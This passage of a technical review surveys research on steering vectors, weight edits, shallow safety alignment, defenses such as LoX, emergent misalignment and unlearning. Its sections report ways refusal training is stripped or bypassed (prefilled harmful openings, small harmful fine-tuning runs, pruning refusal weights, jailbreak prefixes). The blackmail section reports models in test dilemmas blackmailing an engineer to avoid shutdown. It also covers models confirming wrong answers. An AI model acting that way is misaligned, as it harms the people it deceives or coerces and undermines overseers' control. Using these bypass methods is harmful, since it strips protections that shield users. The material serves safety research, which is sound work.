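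Reinforcement learning also shortened the answers of unedited models, from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9, so a score above 100% doesn't necessarily mean that training strengthened the edit. The edited models averaged 59.4 tokens after the same training, so the gap between edited and unedited models shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5. By that comparison, about 77% of the effect remained. The paper doesn't report how long unedited models' answers were after supervised fine-tuning, so the 73% could be too high or too low.

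Supervised fine-tuning left the average refusal rate of unedited models almost unchanged (90% before, 94% after), so refusal returned in the edited models mostly because the training reversed the edit. SOLAR is a partial exception. The same training raised the unedited version's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited version ended at 62%, so some of the edit's effect remained despite its score of −4%.

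Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, or roughly 260, contain refusals, and they think comparatively few discourage brevity. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of refusals to test it. The results also can't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better in general. It used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower, so it may have preserved both edits only because it changed the models less.

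Refusal edits lasted longer in some models than in others, probably because of differences between the models rather than in how selective the edits were. After supervised fine-tuning, the edits kept 38% to 56% of their effect in the Llama models, but only 15% and −4% in Qwen3 and SOLAR. The researchers used a lighter version of the edit on Qwen3 and SOLAR, which usually changes the weights less and has less effect on unrelated prompts. But these two models also lost most of the effect of their brevity edits, which the researchers made in the same way in all five models.

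The study also doesn't compare steered models with models that learned the same behavior through ordinary training. A model fine-tuned to be brief might have lost just as much, or much less, so these figures can't show whether steering is an especially fragile way to change behavior.

### Behavior that returns while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues also measured whether training had undone the change to the weights. Their vector recovery ratio is

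ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖),

where ‖dᵀW‖ is how strongly the matrix W writes along d. The ratio is 0 if that strength has stayed where the edit put it and 1 if it has returned to its original value. Suppose the original strength is 10. An edit with a = 0.5 raises it to 15. If later training lowers it to 14.98, then ρ = (14.98 − 15) / (10 − 15) = 0.004.

Averaged over all 20 runs, training undid about 0.4% of the edit. It undid less than 2% in every run, even where the old behavior had largely returned. The contrast was clearest in SOLAR, where supervised fine-tuning eliminated the brevity edit's effect on answer length, although that training undid no more than 0.1% of the brevity edit in any model.

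Training changed the weights along the edited direction, d, about three times as much as along a random direction, so it had not simply missed d. The old behavior must have returned by some other route, which the researchers didn't trace. They measured only the matrices they had edited, so the route could involve other weights, such as those that determine which tokens the model attends to. They suspect that d no longer controls the behavior once it returns, in which case steering along d again wouldn't help, but they didn't try it.

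### How much else steering changes

Steering a model along a single direction can change many behaviors besides the intended one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along about 50 directions each, and a separate model scored the answers for 67 behaviors. Each direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviors on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

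A single contrast between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, so steering toward brevity is also likely to make a model show less initiative and explain less. Response length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects. Some of these side effects may come from brevity itself rather than from steering, since *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that telling a model to be concise made it seem less expert and less helpful.

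A developer can't reliably predict side effects by checking how similar two behaviors' directions are. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is also the same whichever of the two behaviors the developer steers, so it can't explain side effects that depend on that choice. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

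Prompting is often more precise than steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, measuring how clearly each method expressed a chosen concept in the answers and how it changed eleven other scores. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects. On the smaller model, the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 points out of 2 and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11, while steering with a difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

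How well steering works depends partly on how developers find the direction. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares directions extracted from activations with vectors found by training, and adds both to the model in the same way. On a test with 500 concepts, the best extracted direction scored 0.207 out of 2, while the trained vectors scored 0.867, close to LoRA's 0.914. Doubling the strength of the extracted direction made the text degenerate.

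### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide selectivity, which they call specificity, into three parts. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves closely related behavior that the developer wants to keep. Robust specificity means it preserves that related behavior even under unusual or hostile prompts.

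Researchers steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while still refusing harmful ones. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. On plainly worded harmful requests, the models' safety scores changed by between −10 and +5 points, depending on the method. But when harmful requests were preceded by known jailbreak text (wording that people use to get around safety training), safety scores fell by 5 to 30 points for all 20 combinations of model and method.

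One of the five methods makes its direction perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests, but models steered with it still lost 9 to 25 points of safety under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in Qwen's activations, where disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then make it more willing to answer the disguised ones too. The problem extended beyond refusal. Steering models to rely on the documents in a prompt made them easier to mislead with irrelevant ones.

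Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, looked for this kind of overlap between five categories of request that models refuse, including copyright violations and deception. They described each category by a subspace, here a plane spanned by two directions in the activations. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two such planes, their overlap is

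½‖B₁ᵀB₂‖²,

which is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones. The researchers first removed the components most closely tied to the final choice between refusing and complying, which all the categories share. The average overlap was still 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes.

Intervening on one category also affected the others. In Llama, intervening on a category's plane shifted the model's preference between refusing and complying by an average of 4.06 (in units of log-probability) for that category and 3.71 for the others. Random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller across the three models. However, the planes Sharma and colleagues used still contained the shared refuse-or-comply component, which may account for much of the spillover. The amount of overlap also predicted the size of the spillover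 poorly. The result is good evidence that intervening on refusal for one category affects the others, but weaker evidence that the categories' own content is inseparable.

### Removing the most sensitive directions

If a steering vector mixes useful and harmful components, a developer might be able to remove the harmful ones. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tried to find them by measuring curvature. Let L(v) be a loss that is low when steering with v makes the model begin its answer in the desired way. The matrix of second derivatives,

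H = ∇²L(v),

shows how sharply the loss curves as v changes in each direction. Along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, e₁ to eₖ, a tiny change in v can alter the output a great deal, and differently for different prompts. The researchers subtract those components:

v(cleaned) = v − Σ(eᵢ·v)eᵢ.

Azizi and colleagues usually removed 15 directions, which held only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. If the share removed is ε, the cosine similarity between the original and cleaned vectors is √(1 − ε), or about 0.975 when ε is 5%. The vector's direction therefore barely changes, but its effect can change considerably. The original vectors were meant to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmful requests, but they lowered its refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%. The cleaned vectors raised it to between 88% and 98%. Cleaning improved the result in all 25 combinations of model,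 task and layer that they tested in full answers. In a test on Llama, it also reduced the overall change in the model's predictions to between a quarter and a third of its previous size, which suggests greater selectivity.

The evidence that sharp directions are especially harmful is less convincing. Steering along them alone pushed the model the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, but random directions did so on 60% to 86% in most conditions. The results for full answers are more informative, although each is based on only 50 answers, scored automatically. Removing too many directions also caused harm. On one task with Llama, removing five worked best, and removing 25 gave worse results.

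CIR and MCU also remove a few directions to make an edit more selective, but they choose the directions along which activations vary most. The sharp directions overlapped with those about as much as two random sets would, so removing the high-variance directions will leave most of the sharp ones in place. Nobody has tested whether cleaned vectors last longer once they are in the weights.

### Whether the location matters

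Some methods steer particular attention heads instead of whole layers. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) tested whether choosing the right heads matters. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads and questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With probes, they found the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and compared them with random sets of 16.

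With directions taken from average activations, the located heads worked clearly better than random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The researchers then trained the best possible edit for each set, using a form of LoRA that could change only the chosen heads. Random sets now often did as well as the located heads, and both came close to an edit that could use every head. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 each worked as well on their own as the full edit, and none of the 5 had stood out in the probes.

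As with facts, a successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a behavior is located. The located heads may just suit directions calculated from averages, because the same activations are used to choose the heads and calculate the directions. Location could still affect durability, as Guo and colleagues found for facts, but Wang and Veitch didn't test this by training their edited models further.

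Steering can also succeed without putting the model into the state it would normally use. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. Correctly matched examples also change the model's activations, but the vectors were 26 times as large as that change in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen. When the vectors were shrunk to the size of that change, they had almost no effect.

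The large vector was fairly specific in Llama, where other directions of the same size did little. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well as the intended one, including one built for a different task. A developer who tested only the intended direction would have seen steering succeed in both models and could not have known that Qwen's response was much less specific.

Developers can make a more precise change when they know what a direction represents. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the version of the task, the model applied the next move correctly to the altered state. But they had trained the model to write its state at a known place in the text, and a tendency such as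 brevity has no such place.

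## Training safe behavior narrowly or broadly

In 2024, two studies of open models found that the refusals learned in safety training depended on a small part of the network and on the first few words of each answer.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the weights, about 3% of the total, that Llama 2's chat models needed for refusals but hardly used for anything else. With these weights removed, the models failed to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, up from zero, and lost little general ability.

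*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

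Qi and colleagues suggest that training rewards this shortcut. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would come after one.

Such refusals are easy to bypass and to train away. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the model's answers the most.

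Wei and colleagues studied how much of a model's weights safety depends on, while Qi and colleagues studied which positions in the output it affects. Neither result proves that narrowness caused the fragility. If it did, freezing the critical weights should have helped, but the models then resisted only minor changes. Wei and colleagues, who ran this test, suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. That would also fit the return of refusals in models with steering edits written into their weights.

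Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding about early tokens and tried different remedies. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several attacks that leave the weights unchanged. To protect against fine-tuning, they proposed a training objective that limits how much the first few output tokens can change. This made safety last longer, but it only works if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use it.

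*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change near the start of the answer but replaces the refusal phrase with a written assessment and a decision. Training then affects the whole assessment, with the strongest effect near the decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful answers more clearly as the answers get longer, at least when researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn and read the activations there. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when its activations can be used to identify the answer as harmful.

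### Strengthening what safety training changed

A developer who can't control later fine-tuning has to make the model more resistant to it before release. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this by amplifying the changes that safety training had already made.

Researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on different amounts of safety data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Afterward, the version trained on 22,500 safety examples gave harmful answers to 33% of harmful requests, compared with 15% for the version trained on 65,600. Models also tended to lose more safety when fine-tuning weakened the main directions of the safety update more.

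LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens those directions without any more training. It sets each weight matrix to

W(LoX) = W(base) + ΔW + α·UₖUₖᵀΔW,

where W(base) is the matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change that safety training made. The columns of Uₖ are the k leading directions of ΔW, found by singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the change they account for. Perin and colleagues chose the smallest k for which those directions alone made the base model almost as safe as the fully trained one. That number was 6, in matrices with thousands of directions. They set α to 1.25, so the part of the update along those six directions became 2.25 times as large.

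The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after five kinds of fine-tuning. SafeInst, a comparison method, mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | No defense | LoX | SafeInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Identity shifting (malicious) | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
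| Pure Bad (malicious) | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX helped in every case and barely affected what the model learned from the mathematics data, where accuracy was 36.47% with LoX and 37.07% without. SafeInst did better than LoX against three of the five datasets, but an attacker can leave out the safety examples. The identity-shifting attack succeeded on 42.3% of requests even with LoX. These results all come from one small model released in 2023.

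LoX strengthens a few existing directions in the safety update rather than spreading it over more, and the edit lasts longer. This agrees with evidence from fact editing, where edits that survived fine-tuning had moved activations more than edits that didn't. Perin and colleagues think LoX moves the model to a flatter region, where small changes to the weights do less damage to safety. SAM and BECON aim to do the same.

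### Directions that matter for more than safety

LoX can use directions that matter for safety even if they also matter for other things. Some other defenses block or filter changes along certain directions, which must matter only for safety if the defense is not to interfere with what the model is meant to learn. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such safety-only directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none.

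They obtained candidate directions much as Perin and colleagues did, from the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training. They also tried directions obtained by training with only safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful instructions and kept only the part of each update that lay along the candidate directions.

Training on mathematics and training on harmful behavior put the same share of their updates along those directions, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. In both cases, that part of the update had more effect than an equally large part along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to changes along these directions whatever it is learning. The difference from random directions was sometimes small. At one setting that kept three quarters of the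 directions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness with the leading directions and 3.56 with random ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Filtering didn't work either. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of math problems and harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the candidate directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but mathematical ability fell faster. In two further tests, harmful updates overlapped with safety updates no more than other pairs of updates overlapped with each other, and harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping regions.

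Wei and colleagues could remove refusals without much harm to other abilities, which is compatible with these results because the two studies tested different things. Wei's team used examples of ordinary tasks to exclude weights that those tasks needed, while Ponkshe and colleagues took directions from the whole safety update. Removing refusals is also easier than protecting them, because an attacker has to find only one part that refusals depend on, while a defender has to block every route by which later training could bring harmful answers back. A precise edit may therefore be enough to disable refusals, but locking a few directions is unlikely to make them durable. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so a more complicated structure specific to safety might still exist.

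### Teaching the behavior or the reasons

Even a model that refuses harmful requests can do harm that nobody requested when it acts on its own with software tools. Anthropic tested for this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to train models against such behavior.

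Researchers first tried the most direct approach, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the model never took the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

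In a third dataset, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. This was much less like the test, because the dilemma was the user's and the model took no action. Yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on it also did best in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehavior.

Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the quality of the answers. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the examples had the same subject and format. Training examples that differ from the test therefore don't guarantee that the training will carry over.

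Training on the test also makes the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the dilemmas.

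Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

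Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the models had not fully learned what they were taught. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful about Anthropic's experience, writing in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best.

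### Reaching new situations and surviving later training

An edit that generalizes to new situations won't necessarily survive later training. A model might apply a principle everywhere until someone fine-tunes it, or keep one narrow habit through any amount of fine-tuning. The LoX experiments used ordinary harmful requests to measure how well an edit survives later training. Lindsey's remark and most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments are about whether an edit generalizes to new situations.

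In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The documents may therefore help determine how broadly a later, narrower edit affects a model's behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues ran one test of whether the effect of training on constitutional documents survives further training. They applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first been trained on the documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. But the researchers had chosen reinforcement learning tasks that target harmlessness because these were the most likely to reduce misbehavior. The documents' effect therefore survived training that pushed in the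 same direction, which is a much easier test than fine-tuning on unrelated or harmful data.

OpenAI got worse results with a similar approach. The effects of training on its documents about badly behaved AI tended to fade after reasoning training. They also didn't carry over to realistic chat and agent tests, where a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

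Another OpenAI team made the clearest attempt to measure both properties. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers hadn't trained it for, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

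A model whose extra training conversations were all about health still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. The rewards mattered more than the conversations. A model trained on the full set of conversations, but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, showed no significant improvement on any of the ten tests checked.

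To measure survival, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behavior guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

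Trait training gave little protection against what the fine-tuning directly taught, since health scores still fell a long way. Its main benefit was that the damage spread less to other behavior. But the model without trait training had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit might come from reinforcement learning in general, as the researchers acknowledge. Their test using prompts instead of fine-tuning was fairer because the comparison model had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered average scores by 0.251 in that model and by 0.119 in the model with trait training.

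### Whether harmful training can stay narrow

Training on bad medical advice damaged unrelated behavior, which is an example of emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this fine-tuning could lead to harmful replies even to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored".

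Emergent misalignment makes precise edits harder because the scope of the training examples doesn't determine the scope of the change. It can also occur without harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website and saw some broad misalignment even with the highest-rated answers, though less than with the lowest-rated ones.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether varying the learning rate during training could keep the change narrow, so that a model learned to give risky financial advice without becoming generally misaligned. The search covered 29 learning-rate schedules on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and one dataset of risky financial advice. The researchers looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better on unrelated questions. The few such differences were small, and they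 shrank as the researchers used more test answers, as random variation would. In most of their experiments, a model that had learned its narrow task better was also more broadly misaligned.

The search doesn't prove that narrow training is impossible. It covered only LoRA fine-tuning, and every run used the same objective, which did nothing to preserve the model's other behavior. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did try to preserve it. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the damage to medical questions, using about 300 examples of good behavior on other subjects.

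Mixing these examples into the training data didn't help and made the model slightly worse on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model learned less of the medical behavior. Penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original models' predictions on the good examples worked better. This penalty and DPO gave the best compromises among the seven methods, but every method lost some of the intended change in reducing the spread. Safe LoRA did worst, as one would expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' results, since it projects each update onto directions taken from the difference between base and aligned weights.

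The same trade-off appeared when the training data contained nothing harmful. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. These answers were always correct, so the model always agreed. The model became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. The method that achieved the best compromise removed the part of each training update that would have affected a set of examples in which the model corrected mistakes about capitals. Results varied widely across the six runs, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

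Protective examples often worked only for behavior closely related to them. In the mathematics experiment, only examples about common divisors prevented false agreement on that subject. A developer therefore has to predict where an edit might spread before choosing protective examples.

Unlearning can spread in the same way. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models to stop refusing requests in a single domain, either cybersecurity or safety. This could also make the models less likely to refuse in other domains, and unlearning safety refusals affected areas such as bias more than unlearning cybersecurity refusals did. Training on a small retain set from the affected domains largely restored the lost refusals, while refusals in the target domain stayed low. As in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments,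 containing the edit required examples from the domains it had spread to.

Mushtaq and colleagues found that refusals were more likely to disappear in domains whose early-layer representations resembled the target domain's. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how safe a model's answers to different questions would be after harmful fine-tuning, using only its activations on those questions before fine-tuning. Both measures could help a developer decide which behavior to test first, but neither is accurate enough to replace testing.

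Emergent misalignment has sometimes seemed as easy to undo as to cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training on 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced misaligned answers, and in one setup the model stayed well behaved even when it was trained on risky advice again. At first, this looked like a small edit with broad and durable effects.

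But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made them about the same length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Sudden changes in the direction of the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently match the model's behavior. The experiments used one model and mainly one dataset, though the researchers saw similar trends with medical advice. A developer who repairs a model with a few good examples should make them about as long as the harmful ones, then check whether the repair survives another round of harmful training.

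## Whether precise edits face a structural limit

Narrow edits often fade, but this may be because of the methods tried so far. A structural limit would prevent any precise edit from lasting, however well designed. Researchers have given two explanations that seem to support opposite conclusions.

### Unused directions

Cheng and colleagues offered an explanation for why AlphaEdit's edits often decayed more than MEMIT's. On their account, fine-tuning can overwrite AlphaEdit's changes because those changes lie in directions that nothing else depends on and that barely affect the loss.

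*Distance Is Not Enough* uses the same fact to reach the opposite conclusion. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ contains the factor xⱼ, the activation of that weight's input. If the new training data never activates the input, the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change. An edit to such a weight should therefore survive, which is the reasoning behind FRAG.

A single layer is enough to show how the two arguments fit together. The following example is an illustration, not a model of a real network. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by W, and a developer adds the edit

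v kᵀ/(k·k),

which adds exactly v to the layer's output when the input is the key k. Somebody then takes a training step on another input, x. If e is the error at the layer's output and η is the learning rate, the step changes W by −η e xᵀ, and the output for k changes by

−η e (x·k).

Let k = (1, 0). If x = (0, 1), then x·k = 0 and the edited output doesn't change, no matter how large the error is or how many such steps follow. If x = (0.6, 0.8), then x·k = 0.6. Because x has length 1, the step changes the output for x by −ηe, and it changes the edited output by 60% of that, or −0.6ηe.

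The overwriting argument is therefore incomplete. Training can change the weights along an unused direction, but the loss produces no gradient there unless the training inputs have some component in that direction. Fine-tuning inputs might well have one, because AlphaEdit identifies unused directions from a sample of Wikipedia facts, and multiple-choice questions may produce different activations.

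An edit can also weaken while its own weights stay fixed. Suppose training changes the earlier layers, so that the subject now produces the key (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The edit was written for the old key, so it now contributes only 0.8v. Training on (0, 1) now also affects the subject's output, because the overlap between that input and the new key is 0.6. Such shifts are plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning substantially changed activations in every layer, whereas editing mainly changed them from the edited layer onward.

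The training method also matters, because the formula above assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam or a variant of it, which scales the step for each weight separately. For example, x = (2, 1) and k = (1, −2) are perpendicular. With a single output and a positive error, plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to (2, 1), so the output for k stays the same. Adam's first step changes both weights by about −η, so the output for k changes by about −η(1 − 2) = η. A weight whose gradient is always zero still doesn't move unless the developer also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Adam therefore still protects individual unused weights, which FRAG relies on, but not unused directions that mix many weights, like AlphaEdit's.

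LoRA weakens both kinds of protection. It adds a product BA to W, where A usually starts random and B starts at zero. The first step changes the output for k by −ηe(Ax)·(Ak). With x = (0, 1), k = (1, 0) and a single-row A = (0.6, 0.8), (Ax)·(Ak) is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even though x and k are orthogonal. These effects average to zero over random choices of A and tend to be smaller at higher ranks, but they may not be zero for a particular edit.

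The results in *Distance Is Not Enough* fit the zero-gradient argument fairly well. Its pruning method, FRP, removes weights that matter mainly for the forgotten text. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on retained text alone raised extraction strength by 0.024 for FRP, compared with 0.307 for RMU. When the attacker added the forgotten text, which reactivates the pruned weights' inputs, the rise for FRP doubled to 0.049. The researchers expected this, since they describe their argument as local and first-order, meaning that it covers only small changes around the current weights. A model that had never seen the forgotten text showed no rise after training on retained text, so some of what FRP left behind was still recoverable.

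An edit in an unused part of the model may or may not survive later training. It lasts if that training neither uses the part nor changes the activations that reach it. A developer who knows only that the model doesn't use the part on current text can't tell whether the edit will last.

### What spreading an edit buys

Broader edits might last longer simply because they have more parts, so that some can fail without ending the edit. Suppose an edit has n parts, each survives later training with probability p, the parts survive or fail independently, and the edit works as long as a majority survive. For an odd n, the chance that it works is

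Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j parts out of n. If p = 0.7, five parts give an 84% chance of survival, compared with 70% for a single part. If p = 0.3, five parts give 16% and a single part gives 30%. With fifteen parts, the figures are 95% and 5%. Redundancy helps when each part is more likely than not to survive, and hurts when it isn't.

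Spreading an edit may also lower p, the chance that each part survives. Dividing the same total change among five layers makes each part smaller, and smaller changes may be easier to undo. If the edit holds when at least three of the five parts survive, each part needs about a 61% chance of surviving to match a single part with a 70% chance.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. One fine-tuning run affects every part, and a shift in an early layer changes the keys for all the edited layers above it. If all five parts always survive or fail together, the edit still has a 70% chance of surviving, so spreading it gains nothing. This could be one reason MEMIT's edits, which cover several layers of GPT-2 XL, were less durable than ROME's single-layer edits in Wen and Zhang's tests.

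The majority rule suits an added fact, whose parts add up to one answer. Removing a capability is different if it has several routes and any one of them can bring it back, because the edit then has to keep them all blocked. With five routes and a 70% chance of each staying blocked, the chance that all five do is 17%. So having more parts doesn't explain why UNDO lasts. UNDO damages the weights that all the routes depend on, so it doesn't have to block them one at a time.

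### A limit on removing overlapping concepts

The closest thing to a proved limit on precision comes from image models. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied models that turn text into pictures, and asked whether a developer can remove one concept, such as horses, without harming related ones, such as donkeys. Their theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

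The symbols have these meanings:

- κ is entanglement. Each concept occupies a region of activations, made up of the activations for all prompts that produce it, plus a small margin. κ is the share of the target's region, by volume, that other concepts' regions also cover.
- ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is a limit on how far the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts, on average.
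- L limits how sharply the output responds. If activations move by a distance d, the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most Ld.

The proof has three steps. First, a prompt in the target's region produces the target before the edit, but does so with probability at most ε afterward. The probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε, so the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Second, some prompts about other concepts have activations in the shared part of the region, and the proof assumes these activations move at least as far. Third, if such prompts make up at least a fraction κ of all prompts about other concepts, the average movement across that whole group is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

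Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 for Stable Diffusion v1.4, and κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. With ε = 0.05, the theorem gives a minimum average movement of about 4.4 for removing horses and 1.5 for castles. If κ is above zero, no method can achieve both ε = 0 and γ = 0.

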